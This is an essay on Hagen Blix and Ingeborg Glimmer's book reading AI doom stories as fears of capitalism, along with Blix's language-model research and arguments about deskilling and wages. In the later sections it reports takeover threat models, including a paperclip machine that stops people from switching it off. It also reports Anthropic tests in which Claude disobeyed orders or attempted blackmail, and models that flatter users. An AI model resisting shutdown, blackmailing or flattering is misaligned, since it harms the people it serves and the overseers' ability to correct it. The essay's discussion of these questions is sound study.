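# Hagen Blix and "Why We Fear AI": fears of artificial intelligence read as fears of capitalism

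## Hagen Blix, his research on language models, and the book

*Why We Fear AI* (2025) is a book by Hagen Blix, a linguist and cognitive scientist, and Ingeborg Glimmer, a computer scientist. Its subtitle is *On the Interpretation of Nightmares*, and the nightmares are stories in which artificial intelligence escapes control and enslaves or kills everyone. Blix and Glimmer argue that these stories grip people because they resemble the economy people already live in, which is driven by profit no matter who is in charge. They add that the stories mean different things to the people who own the machines and the people who work for those owners. Their argument rests partly on a view of what AI systems are, a question Blix approached through language research before he wrote about the politics of AI.

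### From grammar to language models

Blix studied linguistics in Leipzig and Vienna and then, from 2016 to 2023, did a doctorate at New York University under the linguist Alec Marantz. Most of the work he lists in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) concerns syntax, how words combine into sentences, and morphology, how smaller parts combine into words. He has published on verb agreement in the South Caucasian languages, the family that includes Georgian, and on how nouns mark number in Kipsigis, a language of Kenya. On his website Blix calls himself an "occasional AI researcher", and he has written only a few papers on AI, all with co-authors.

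Blix said in Convergence Magazine's podcast interview *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix* that his interest in AI began as technical curiosity. Engineers had built a new kind of language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text), and linguists could see that something was happening. The political questions came later. He described Glimmer as a computer scientist who works as a researcher in industry.

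The earliest of the AI papers came out of a seminar at New York University in spring 2019. It had sixteen authors and dealt with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, tested how much English grammar BERT had picked up by looking at words like "any" and "ever", which need the right surroundings, such as a negation. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is grammatical, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word also has to stand within the reach of the negation, which linguists call its scope, so "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is ungrammatical too.

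The team generated 136,000 sentences covering nine grammatical contexts, including negation, conditionals, questions and "only". For nearly all of them, they independently varied whether the licensing word was present, whether "any" or "ever" was present, and whether it was in the right place. This produced eight versions of each sentence, some acceptable and some not. Native speakers who rated a sample of 500 agreed with the intended labels 82.8% of the time. The team then tested BERT in five ways. They had it judge individual sentences, compared its judgments on pairs of near-identical sentences under a strict rule and a lenient one, had it fill in blanks, and trained small classifiers to detect grammatical features in its internal representations.

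The results depended on the method. BERT was close to perfect on the lenient test, which only required it to score the good sentence above the bad one. On the strict test, which required it to label both correctly, it did worse whenever the two sentences differed in the licensing word or in scope. When the team trained it on eight kinds of surroundings and tested it on the ninth, the correlation with the right answers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was above 0.9 for conditionals and ordinary negation but only 0.58 for simple questions. Someone who ran only the lenient test would have concluded that BERT had mastered the rule. Still, BERT detected scope better than a crude baseline that ignores word order, so it had learned something about sentence structure from training on text.

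Two years later Blix turned to a model that passed moral judgments. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had built Delphi, which took a short description such as "killing a bear to save your child" and returned a verdict such as "It's okay". Blix and Zeerak Talat shared first authorship of a reply, which appeared first as a preprint, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), and then in a reworked conference version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). The reply is an audit of whether Delphi's data, its presumed training objective and its makers' claims were consistent with one another, and it contains no experiment.

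Their central argument starts from the training. The data consist of pairs, a situation *s* and a judgment *j* that a person wrote about it. Training presumably minimises the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all pairs, which raises the probability that the model gives to the judgment the person wrote. If this works perfectly, the program answers as the people behind the data would have answered when they were asked. Those people were a particular group. Three of the five source datasets drew wholly or largely on one Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In the datasets that give details of their paid annotators, most were white and American. Some of the judgments had nothing to do with morality. For example, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy.

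Talat and colleagues argue that a bigger and more varied crowd would not have helped. When visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the average guess comes close because the ox has an actual weight. Moral answers can't be checked against a measurement, and majorities have been wrong. The team point to anti-Roma prejudice, which most people in some parts of Europe share today. They also argue that a program that answers "you shouldn't" is telling someone what to do, although Delphi's makers had already said they were only describing what people think. Nobody can argue with the program or hold it to account, which is why the team use the phrase "unsafe at any accuracy". They would rather have machines with built-in safety features, like seat belts in a car, than machines that reason about ethics.

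The point about averaging has held up well. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a separate test of Delphi, found that its answers tended to mirror the moral views of the groups its annotators came from. The point applies less to a system that works from stated principles, which users can at least read and dispute. The claim that models lack agency has weaker support, because Talat and colleagues take it from other scholars' theoretical work and do not test it. They also softened it after the preprint, where they wrote that current models have nothing resembling consciousness or agency. The conference version leaves out consciousness.

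One passage in the reply anticipates the book. The crowd-workers made moral judgments, and each could have answered for their own. Training turned their work into something they neither controlled nor knew about, and the finished program's output counted as the voice of "the people" and, conveniently, of no particular person or company.

The most recent of the three papers, *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025), returns to grammar on a far larger scale. It tests whether language models can reproduce both the typical form and the range of human writing. The researchers collected about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles, 600,000 news articles and 600,000 threads from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They gave a model the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of each news article or the title of each thread, and had it write the rest. They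 used open models from Meta's Llama family and the French company Mistral. They then compared the human and generated texts on a readability score and on four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases sit inside other phrases.

Model text varied less than human text on almost every measure. The readability score is the American school grade needed to read a text. The original news articles averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.2, while Llama 2's text averaged 12.7 with a standard deviation of 2.1, and Llama 3.3's averaged 13.8 with a standard deviation of 3.2. Unusually complex sentences were mostly rarer in model text too. The one clear exception was the depth of phrases in the simple explanations, where models varied about as much as people. On average, models made news and Wikipedia somewhat harder to read than the originals and the simple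 explanations simpler, as though they were exaggerating each style. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models encode differences between kinds of text, because a model that blended all its training text into one neutral prose would not do this.

I would not lean on the 8.2.

The team computed readability on uncleaned articles, so lists and broken punctuation may have inflated the spread of scores for human text. On Wikipedia the gap was much smaller, with a spread of 2.7 for human text and 2.1 for the models' text. The prompts also always asked for "well-written" text, which encourages similar outputs. The narrowing also appears in the cleaned, sentence-by-sentence measures, so the general finding holds for the models tested, which were open models now well behind the best.

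### What a language model does, in Blix's account

In the interview, Blix describes training in its simplest form, in which developers blank out some words in a text, have the machine predict them, and repeat this trillions of times. The machine ends up with a good statistical representation of "what text usually looks like". He says its makers know what it does at each step of the learning, but do not know what it has learned beyond that abstract description. He also points out that a model will write about a hug, or about sand between the fingers, as fluently as about anything else, though nobody has recorded those sensations in a form it could train on.

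Blix uses linguistics to explain why it feels as if someone were there when a machine produces language. If a friend says "I ate some of the cake", the listener concludes that some cake is left, though the words do not state this. The listener gets there by unconsciously asking why the friend did not say "all". Linguists call such a conclusion an implicature, and it relies on theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking. People make these inferences with any language they meet, and Blix stresses that they cannot stop, even when they know that a machine produced the words.

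He and Glimmer credit the argument to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of large language models. According to the paper, readers always build a partial picture of whoever produced a text and use it to work out what the text means. When a language model produced the text, that picture matches no one, because the training data contained only the forms of language and no shared thoughts. Bender, Gebru and colleagues therefore place the text's coherence "in the eye of the beholder" and call the model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms it has observed according to how likely they are to combine.

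Blix's own papers support some of this. The BERT study and *Domain Regeneration* both show that models absorb patterns from text, including quite abstract ones, and that the result differs measurably from human language. Neither tested whether a model understands anything or how readers respond to machine text. For those claims, he relies on Bender and Gebru's theoretical argument and on general findings about conversation.

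Some of what language models did in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the view that they are parrots. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. He also reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean has no theory of mind and cannot read a text charitably, so the proof's correctness does not depend on a generous reader.

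The research group Epoch AI reported less impressive results the same autumn. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

"What text usually looks like" is therefore a fair description of how training begins but a poor guide to what the finished system can do. Ju and colleagues note that later stages of training, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions or suit people's preferences, may make its output less like the text it first learned from. Whether a model has intentions or experiences is a separate question, which a proof does not settle. Most of the book's economic argument does not depend on the answer,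 since an employer can replace a worker with a capable machine either way. But the argument does need Blix's view to support the claim that people who sense an author behind machine text are sensing someone who does not exist.

### The book and its question

Blix and Glimmer open with the worst fears about AI. An article in Time magazine warned that everyone on Earth would most likely die. The heads of three of the largest AI laboratories signed a one-sentence open letter that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls AI an existential risk. The term normally means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, but Schmidt defines it as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which is far less than extinction.

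Schmidt also funds companies that sell AI to the military, and the two authors grant that frightening talk can be a sales pitch. But since that explains only why sellers tell these stories, they set out in the book to explain why the stories catch on with people who have no chatbots or weapons to sell.

Blix and Glimmer find a first hint in a remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who told an interviewer that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". On this view, people dread how capitalism will use technology against them. Blix and Glimmer then ask who these people are. In the book, capital means assets such as money, machines or patents that their owners use to make more money. Some people live from owning such assets, and everyone else lives by working for those who do. A person's class position is their place in this arrangement. Schmidt will probably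 be among those who use technology against others. The American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 for limits on automation worried about having it used against them. If Chiang is right, Schmidt and the dockworkers cannot fear the same thing, even when they describe their fears in the same way.

In the first chapter, Blix and Glimmer also explain why they think people imagine AI as having a will of its own. Competition forces firms to seek profit, and a manager who refuses will soon lose the job to someone who does not. This pressure looks like a will but belongs to nobody in particular, and they call it the will of capital. People find a will without an owner as hard to imagine as a text without an author. So when a machine that is itself a costly piece of capital begins to produce language, they suggest, people imagine that the machine is both the author of the text and the owner of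 the will. An example is the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Safety researchers use it to illustrate the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Blix and Glimmer read it as a description of profit-seeking.

They call this a "suspicion", which is a fitting word because the introduction and first chapter argue from what people in different positions stand to gain or lose, without surveys of what owners and workers actually fear. Explaining why a story appeals to people also doesn't show whether the danger in it is real.

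The book has two parts and five chapters. Part one contains a short opening chapter, "Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence", and a much longer one, "Resistance Is Futile: There Is No Alternative". In the interview, Blix says this part follows how technology became harder for its users to understand, and how that taught people to defer to experts and see the course of events as inevitable. Part two has three chapters, on oppression and control, AI in the economy, and professionals, the last titled "Which Side Are You On".

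## The paperclip machine and the warehouse camera: the book's reading of AI doom

### A will that belongs to nobody

Blix and Glimmer start with oil, which people keep drilling for although they know what burning it does to the climate. Hardly anyone would say they chose the result. Blix and Glimmer compare this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to carry water, can't stop them and causes a flood. But oil wells run on human labour, not magic, so something else has to explain why nobody stops the drilling.

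Blix and Glimmer attribute this to the will of capital, under which anyone who tried to act against it would lose their job. In an interview with Convergence Magazine, Blix imagines a chief executive of ExxonMobil who reads about climate change and decides to leave the oil in the ground. Expected profits fall, the share price falls with them, and the shareholders vote in someone who will drill. New shareholders would do the same. From outside, ExxonMobil appears to want the oil, and it would still appear to if everyone in the company were replaced. The book describes an oil well as a technology that can extract oil but, as capital, has to.

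The next step comes from the British cultural critic Mark Fisher, who held that global capitalism has no centre and that this is "radically unthinkable". He thought people go on feeling that someone must be in charge and could decide otherwise, even when they know better. Blix's example is privatisation. A government sells a public service such as the railways, the service gets worse, and people blame the government for something it no longer does. This example is weaker than the oil company because the angry passengers may not be confused. The government did decide to sell, and it can often still regulate the trains or buy them back.

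A machine that talks invites the same mistake. Blix and Glimmer think people imagine a single person who is both the missing author of its words and the missing owner of the will. To picture what this person wants, people draw on the only self-driving technology they have lived with, machinery that has to make a profit. So they imagine a future AI that takes everything and never has enough.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The sorcerer's apprentice is best known from Goethe's 1797 poem, but Goethe took the plot from Lucian, who wrote in Greek in the second century. Stories about tools that won't stop are therefore much older than capitalism. Capitalism may well make such stories more vivid, but it can't be their only source.

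In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review for the socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*, Nicolas Villarreal (2025) objects to the idea of a will of capital, arguing that capitalists can defy it. If they don't compete too fiercely with one another, they can decide together to invest less. Villarreal thinks they have done this for decades, letting industry decay while they kept their own position. He grants that Blix and Glimmer mostly use the idea more narrowly, to describe the pressure to automate and cut costs wherever production goes on, and he thinks it works for that purpose.

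The two sides are partly talking about different things, because Blix's oil executive acts alone and Villarreal's capitalists act together. The difference matters for AI because the companies building the most capable systems are few enough to reach an agreement. A company that stopped alone could lose its place to the others, as Blix would expect. If they all stopped together, none would gain on the rest, and Villarreal's point would hold.

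### The paperclip story, with and without profit

The paperclip story goes back to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He imagined a superintelligence, a machine with intellectual abilities far beyond any human's, whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly make paperclip production its top goal. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The product is deliberately dull. According to *paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the thinking about AI risk developed, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and people don't have strong feelings about paperclips the way they do about curing cancer.

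To Blix and Glimmer, the paperclip story is the sorcerer's apprentice moved into a factory. They think the new setting should have made it obvious that the danger lies in what people do with tools when the drive for profit directs them. Instead, the blame falls on the machine's intelligence, even though the machine has the same goal as a corporate board. Blix said in the interview that the oil well "is already doing this".

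Capitalism and Bostrom's paperclip machine both pursue a single quantity without limit and do their damage as a side effect. But a paperclip company needs living customers and stops making paperclips when it can't sell them, while Bostrom's machine doesn't need people at all.

The machine doesn't need a profit motive either. Suppose it could make a billion paperclips if it ran undisturbed, and there is a one in ten chance that people will switch it off before it starts. Preventing this would gain it 100 million paperclips on average. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* quotes a version of the story in which the machine would be better off without humans because they might switch it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that might turn all available matter into computer processors to prove the Riemann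 hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when the page was written. Another machine is meant to increase human happiness but measures it by counting smiles, so it rearranges everyone's face into a smile.

Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being stopped, since both help with nearly any goal. Companies grow AI systems through training, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the systems may come out with "weird alien drives" that nobody asked for. His worry differs from the lesson many readers take from the paperclip story, which is to word instructions carefully. If the systems also become far more capable than people, he argues, they rearrange the world for their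 own purposes "and we die as a side effect".

The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou, who shares some of Blix and Glimmer's suspicions, has a good objection to this. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, he accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of modelling their AI on a greedy Silicon Valley billionaire. He also says the reasoning goes wrong by assuming that anyone who wants some power wants all of it. A man who wants to cross the street doesn't set out to conquer the city, even if owning it would make crossing slightly easier.

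Whether this works depends on the goal. Someone who wants to cross a street is finished on reaching the other side, but a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible is never finished. The Riemann example falls in between, because the goal has an end but more computing power always raises the chance of reaching it. Nobody knows yet which kind of goal training tends to produce in very capable systems. Pressing this point would have served Blix and Glimmer better than the comparison with oil.

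### Who is afraid of what

Blix and Glimmer's most original claim is that different classes interpret the same AI takeover story differently. Blix assumes in the interview that most capitalists would prefer a habitable planet but can't imagine giving up their wealth, so climate change looks inevitable to them. A story about an unstoppable force that ruins the Earth then feels true to them. An early description of the book from its publisher gives another reason the story feels true to capitalists, which is that they fear their workers will revolt.

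Blix's example for workers is an Amazon warehouse, where software analyzes video of people putting goods into storage, which Amazon calls stowing, and scores how well and how fast they do it. Managers used to make that judgement themselves. Now they receive a score, and a stower with bad scores may be out of a job by the next week. Blix says the machine is not really in charge, since it serves Amazon's interests and a person still reads the scores. But people feel the last link in a chain of command most strongly, and for stowers that link is a machine, so stories about machines taking over resemble something they already experience at work.

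The argument about professionals, which Villarreal quotes at length, starts from the same warehouse. Blix and Glimmer observe that Amazon had automated the scoring but not yet the stowing, although supervisors rank above stowers. They think this is because scoring is easier. Stowers have to know the rules to follow them, so they can already do what the scorer does, and they also have to handle real objects in real time. The job with more power therefore needed less intelligence, which counts against the belief that people at the top are there because they are clever. Blix and Glimmer conclude that the scoring software, not a stowing robot, reminds people of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. People higher up, they write, find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

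The ranking of the two tasks is plausible, though a little less clear-cut than they suggest. A camera system must detect from images what a stower can feel with both hands.

Villarreal doubts that people find surveillance software scarier than robots and points to the comments under videos by Boston Dynamics, a company that makes walking robots. He thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could turn to any purpose, so a robot frightens them more as it becomes more dexterous. Comments under a video are poor evidence, but Blix and Glimmer offer no better evidence for their claim about Skynet. The 2023 extinction letter also followed the success of chatbots, which have no bodies and don't supervise anyone. That fits a fear of general abilities better than a fear of surveillance or robots.

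Blix and Glimmer return to the link between intelligence and rank when they write about Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He puts the chance that AI takes control at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In an interview quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he argued the point partly by asking how many cases the interviewer knew of in which a much less smart thing controls a much smarter one. The interviewer said zero.

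The fullest account of the book's answer is a hostile review by a reader from January 2026. According to the reviewer, Blix and Glimmer take Hinton to be talking about more and less intelligent people within a society, and they explain his claim as an unconscious defence of his own class position. They allow that he may have meant species, but reply that in that case no one can say whether people control potatoes or potatoes control people. The reviewer finds all this unfair, not least because Hinton regularly argues for socialism.

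If that account is right, the passage is weak. Hinton's claim is plainly false of people, since clever employees take orders from duller bosses every day, which is a good reason to think he meant something else. *The AIs Are No Longer Science Fiction* quotes his Nobel banquet speech, in which he spoke of "digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves". Farmers can stop planting potatoes without the potatoes being able to prevent it, even though the plant has done well from farmers carrying it around the world.

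Blix and Glimmer might have agreed more with another of Hinton's arguments. As Noema reports his view, superintelligent systems would compete, the ones that grabbed the most resources would win, and competition would push the most intelligent systems to be the most aggressive. As in the oil executive's case, competition would produce this outcome even if none of the systems wanted it.

Opinion polls offer a partial check on the class reading. Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal American group, asked workers in 2026 what they expected from AI. Semafor reported that four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more thought it would improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. According to Common Dreams, 6% of respondents said workers would be the ones to benefit. Ashley Gold's Axios article *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* describes a late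 2025 poll of 3,048 lower-wage workers. In that poll, 52% felt negative about AI and 70% would stop companies from developing technology that could eliminate many jobs.

So income does shape what people expect from AI at work, much as Blix and Glimmer would predict. But well-paid professionals are the most hopeful about their own jobs, which they should not be if they dreaded being treated like warehouse staff. A defender of the book could answer that the professionals who warn of doom are a small group and that most people earning $100,000 are not among them. That may be true, but it would limit the book's claim to that small group rather than well-paid professionals as a class.

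Attitudes to AI differ by gender as well as class. JFF, an American organisation concerned with work and education, found that 47% of men but only 31% of women were optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. This 16-point gap is not much smaller than the 21-point gap between high and low earners in the Ipsos poll, though the questions differed. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* recorded rising concern among the young. Economic worry seems to be widespread. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported that 73% of about 2,500 working-class American voters surveyed were worried about job losses. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten of the public were worried about AI's economic impact.

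The evidence so far concerns work rather than the nightmares about AI that the book interprets. The closest figure comes from JFF (2026), where 46% named overreliance on AI or loss of human control among their main concerns, about the same share as the 45% who named jobs and wages. This shows that fear of losing control isn't limited to billionaires, but the category covers both a student who relies on a chatbot and an AI that seizes power. Testing Blix and Glimmer's reading properly would require asking owners, managers and warehouse workers what they picture when they imagine an AI takeover.

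### Why a story resonates and whether it is true

In a sentence from the book's second chapter, quoted in Working Library's *Promises and perils*, Blix and Glimmer say that stories about AI ring true because they reflect real experiences of technology and capitalism, "not because the AI is poised to hunt all of us down". They may be right about the experiences, but that doesn't mean they are right about the AI. Fear of climate change surely reflects people's experience of capitalism too, and the planet is still warming.

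Villarreal makes a related complaint. People who warn of runaway AI have set out detailed reasons in many essays and videos, and he finds that Blix and Glimmer never take those reasons seriously. Their first chapter, at least, supports him, since it retells the paperclip story without the part about switching the machine off. Villarreal adds that the ideas came from isolated teenagers with an interest in science who met on forums such as LessWrong, not from anxious professionals. Blix and Glimmer have an answer to this, because ideas also need money to spread, and class may explain who funded these even if it doesn't explain their origin. Konstantinou notes that Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, helped pay for Yudkowsky's institute.

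Blix's best reply is that capitalism makes the danger from AI worse, so the two needn't be treated as rivals. Profit decides which systems companies build, how long they test them and how soon they release them. A laboratory that holds a model back for another six months of checks may lose its customers to one that doesn't, just as the oil executive loses the job. On this view, Soares explains what could go wrong inside the machine, and Blix explains why companies would build it anyway. The position is strong, but Blix can't hold it and also call the danger imaginary, as he and Glimmer do on the publisher's page when they tell readers to fight capitalism and "not imaginary future AI overlords".

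The heads of the leading laboratories behave much as this combined view would predict. As Konstantinou points out, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction letter in May 2023, and they are still racing to build the technology it warns about. Amodei has put the chance "that things go really, really badly" at 25%. One explanation is what Blix and Glimmer call the universal response to such dilemmas: "If we don't do it, someone else will." Konstantinou allows for another, that these men believe they alone can guide everyone to safety, which would be vanity rather than market pressure.

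Commercial pressure could explain why companies keep building AI despite such risks, but it is less useful for explaining why a model might be misaligned.

Two of the failures that Konstantinou lists show the difference. Many current systems flatter their users and mirror their beliefs, and a company that wants people to come back has a reason to tolerate this. But Anthropic also contrived test scenarios in which its model Claude disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees, and no owner profits from a model that blackmails employees. In the interview that Mind Revolution quotes, Hinton gives the technical explanation: a system that can reason will see that it can't reach its goals if it ceases to exist. Anthropic designed the scenarios to find out how dangerous its systems were, so they show that a model can behave this way but don't measure how often it would.

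The class reading is more helpful on what alignment is supposed to achieve. Hinton, in a talk reported by MIT Sloan, describes the aim as making sure that even machines smarter than people "do things that are beneficial for us". Blix and Glimmer ask who belongs to this "us". Konstantinou shares their worry. He is afraid that alignment will succeed and that very powerful systems will serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders. The scoring software in the warehouse already does what Amazon wants, and the stower is still afraid of it.

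## The machinist and the translator: AI as pressure on wages

Amazon's scoring software took over a judgement that supervisors used to make. Blix sees this as one case of a long-standing practice in which employers move what workers know into a tool and then pay the workers less. He calls it deskilling and takes the idea from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, an American socialist who had trained as a coppersmith. In the interview with Convergence Magazine, Blix recommends Braverman's book to anyone who wants to read only one book about AI, although it came out almost fifty years before ChatGPT.

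Braverman argued that managers split skilled work by moving the planning into an office and leaving workers on the shop floor to carry out the plan. Workers who only carry out a plan need little training and are easy to replace, so the firm can pay them less.

### The machinist

Blix gives the example of machinists who cut complicated metal parts for industrial machinery. The parts had to be very precise, and a shop might need only a few of each kind, so a good machinist could ask for high pay. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, tools took over more and more of the job, ending with the computer-controlled cutting machine. Someone loads a three-dimensional model of the part and the machine calculates the path its cutting heads have to follow, so part of what the machinist knew now belongs to the machine's owner.

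Blix says that deskilling lowers what an employer has to pay for a skill, even when workers like the machinist have lost none of their ability.

If a machinist earns $30 an hour and takes an hour to make each part, each part costs $30 in labour. A machine that halves the time cuts this cost to $15. So does a machine that is so easy to run that the firm can pay $15 an hour, though each part still takes an hour. The machinist earns the same wage and makes twice as many parts with the faster machine, but earns half as much for making the same number of parts with the easier one. Blix says the two look exactly the same on a balance sheet.

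This is true of labour costs but not of a firm's other costs. If the cutting machine costs $20 an hour to own and run, each part originally costs $50. Halving the time reduces that to $25, while halving the wage reduces it only to $35. A firm with expensive machines therefore has a reason to prefer speed. A weaker form of Blix's point still holds, because the firm benefits from either saving and has no reason of its own to protect the machinist.

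Somebody also has to design and program the cutting machines, and that person earns more than before. Blix argues that a firm pays for this only if it saves more on the wages of the people who use the machines. It wouldn't pay a machine's maker an extra $20 to save $15 on its users. So the total paid in wages falls, while the gap between maker and user grows. Later another tool takes over part of the maker's job, and the process repeats with the maker in the user's position.

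The calculation assumes that the firm makes the same number of parts. If cheaper parts sell much better, the firm may hire more people, and total wages can rise even though it pays less in wages per part.

With AI, firms seem to meet Blix's condition easily. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of what firms spend on labour and on AI, found that the most exposed firms replaced each dollar of labour with three cents of AI. Firms that had spent more on online marketplaces, where they can hire freelancers, were more likely to switch. The study doesn't conclude that AI reduces the demand for labour overall, because firms may also need more people to set up and maintain the AI.

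### The translator and the public defender

Blix and Glimmer describe language models as a way to industrialise the production of language. Much office work had escaped the mechanisation that machinists faced because people write each document only once, and it made no sense to build a machine for a single letter. People can use the same language model to attempt any letter, contract or manual.

Blix expects work produced with AI to compete on price, as cheap furniture and clothes do. He imagines a seller who offers 20% lower quality at an 80% lower price. Clients who would once have paid for a good translation now compare its price with that of a poor one, so good translators have to charge less or lose the job. Many end up correcting machine translations at piece rates.

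*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same change from the translators' side. The translators had found their own uses for AI, but they objected to clients who run a text through a machine and then ask a translator to fix the result, sometimes in snippets without context. One translator felt pressure to work faster than their own standards allowed. The study calls this deskilling, meaning that the job has narrowed, but gives no figures on pay. It therefore supports what Blix says about the work but not about wages.

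Blix's seller offers four times as much quality per dollar, and some buyers could never have afforded a translator. Whether the bargain is bad depends on who suffers from the mistakes.

His clearest example of this is the public defender, a lawyer the state pays to represent people who can't afford one. With AI, the defender takes twice as many cases and wins less often. If a defender used to win 30 cases out of 100 and now wins 50 out of 200, the defender wins more cases than before, and the state pays half as much per case. But two defenders working the old way would have won 60 of those 200 cases. The second defender is now out of a job, and ten people who would have won now lose, some of whom may go to prison.

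These numbers are invented, including the drop in the success rate. An AI that found arguments a tired lawyer had missed could raise the success rate. But the example shows why cases per lawyer is a bad measure of productivity when the person who needs the help isn't the one paying for it.

### Enclosure, and what workers lose

A machinist's employer could learn the job by watching, while the makers of language models learned from text people put on the internet. Blix and Glimmer call this a kind of enclosure. The term comes from England, where landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed their animals. Villagers who could no longer live off the land had to work for wages.

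Blix concedes the obvious difference that the text is still on the internet for anyone to read, and that it "reappears inside" the machines. Villarreal thinks this ruins the comparison. He adds that many models are open for anyone to download and use, and that chatbots spread knowledge rather than lock it up. He wrote a Python program in a few days with a chatbot's help, though he hardly knew the language.

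Villarreal is right about access, since a translator can still read every text the model learned from. "Enclosure" is therefore a poor name for what has happened to translators. They have still lost the advantage of being among the few people who could do the job, and an open model makes this worse, because a free competitor pushes prices down further than an expensive one.

The loss continues after training. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that translators who correct machine output produce pairs of errors and corrections, which are excellent training data. They get no extra pay for this and usually have no rights over the result.

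In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li explain what is going on better than the comparison with fences does. In their economic model, workers who know that an employer will train AI on what they do hold back some of their knowledge. Giving each worker ownership of their own data fixes that, but each worker who sells makes the employer less dependent on the rest, so all of them may end up worse off. When the workers own the data together, they can share what they know and still bargain over the gains. Some real workers have gone further than holding back knowledge and sabotaged their company's AI. In *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) links the sabotage to smaller paychecks.

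Villarreal also objects that firms use AI to keep smaller staffs of skilled people who work faster, for example in software, as well as to bring less skilled workers up to standard. Blix and Glimmer had partly anticipated this. In a passage that A Working Library quotes, they discuss the "10x engineer", a programmer supposedly worth ten ordinary ones, and argue that the value such a person adds is the wages of the other nine. But Villarreal describes the remaining programmer as more capable than before, while A Working Library expects that programmer's pay to fall as well, because so many others could take over the job.

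### What has happened to wages

The best evidence for Blix's argument comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, compared kinds of work that a language model can largely do with kinds it can't, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both kinds equally. They measured how well a freelancer's profile and hourly rate each predicted demand for that person's work.

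According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), the study followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, and translation was the work most exposed to AI on the site. Demand for exposed work fell by about 7%. Freelancers' profiles became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became about 1.1% more useful. UCLA Anderson Review reports that by the end of the period, cheaper freelancers were winning 7.9% more contracts in the most exposed jobs.

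Clients on Upwork seem to care less about skill. Chatbots help everyone write an impressive profile, but distrust of profiles probably isn't the whole explanation, because ratings from past clients lost about as much of their predictive power as freelancers' descriptions of themselves (2.9% against 2.8%), and freelancers can't use a chatbot to improve those ratings. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on another freelance site did begin to discount cover letters once AI could write them. Siddiq and Zhang can't fully rule out that the jobs on Upwork changed, perhaps because clients stopped posting the ones that needed an expert.

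The study shows work moving to people who charge less, though it doesn't show that any particular translator cut their rates. A translator who refuses to cut theirs can still lose income that way.

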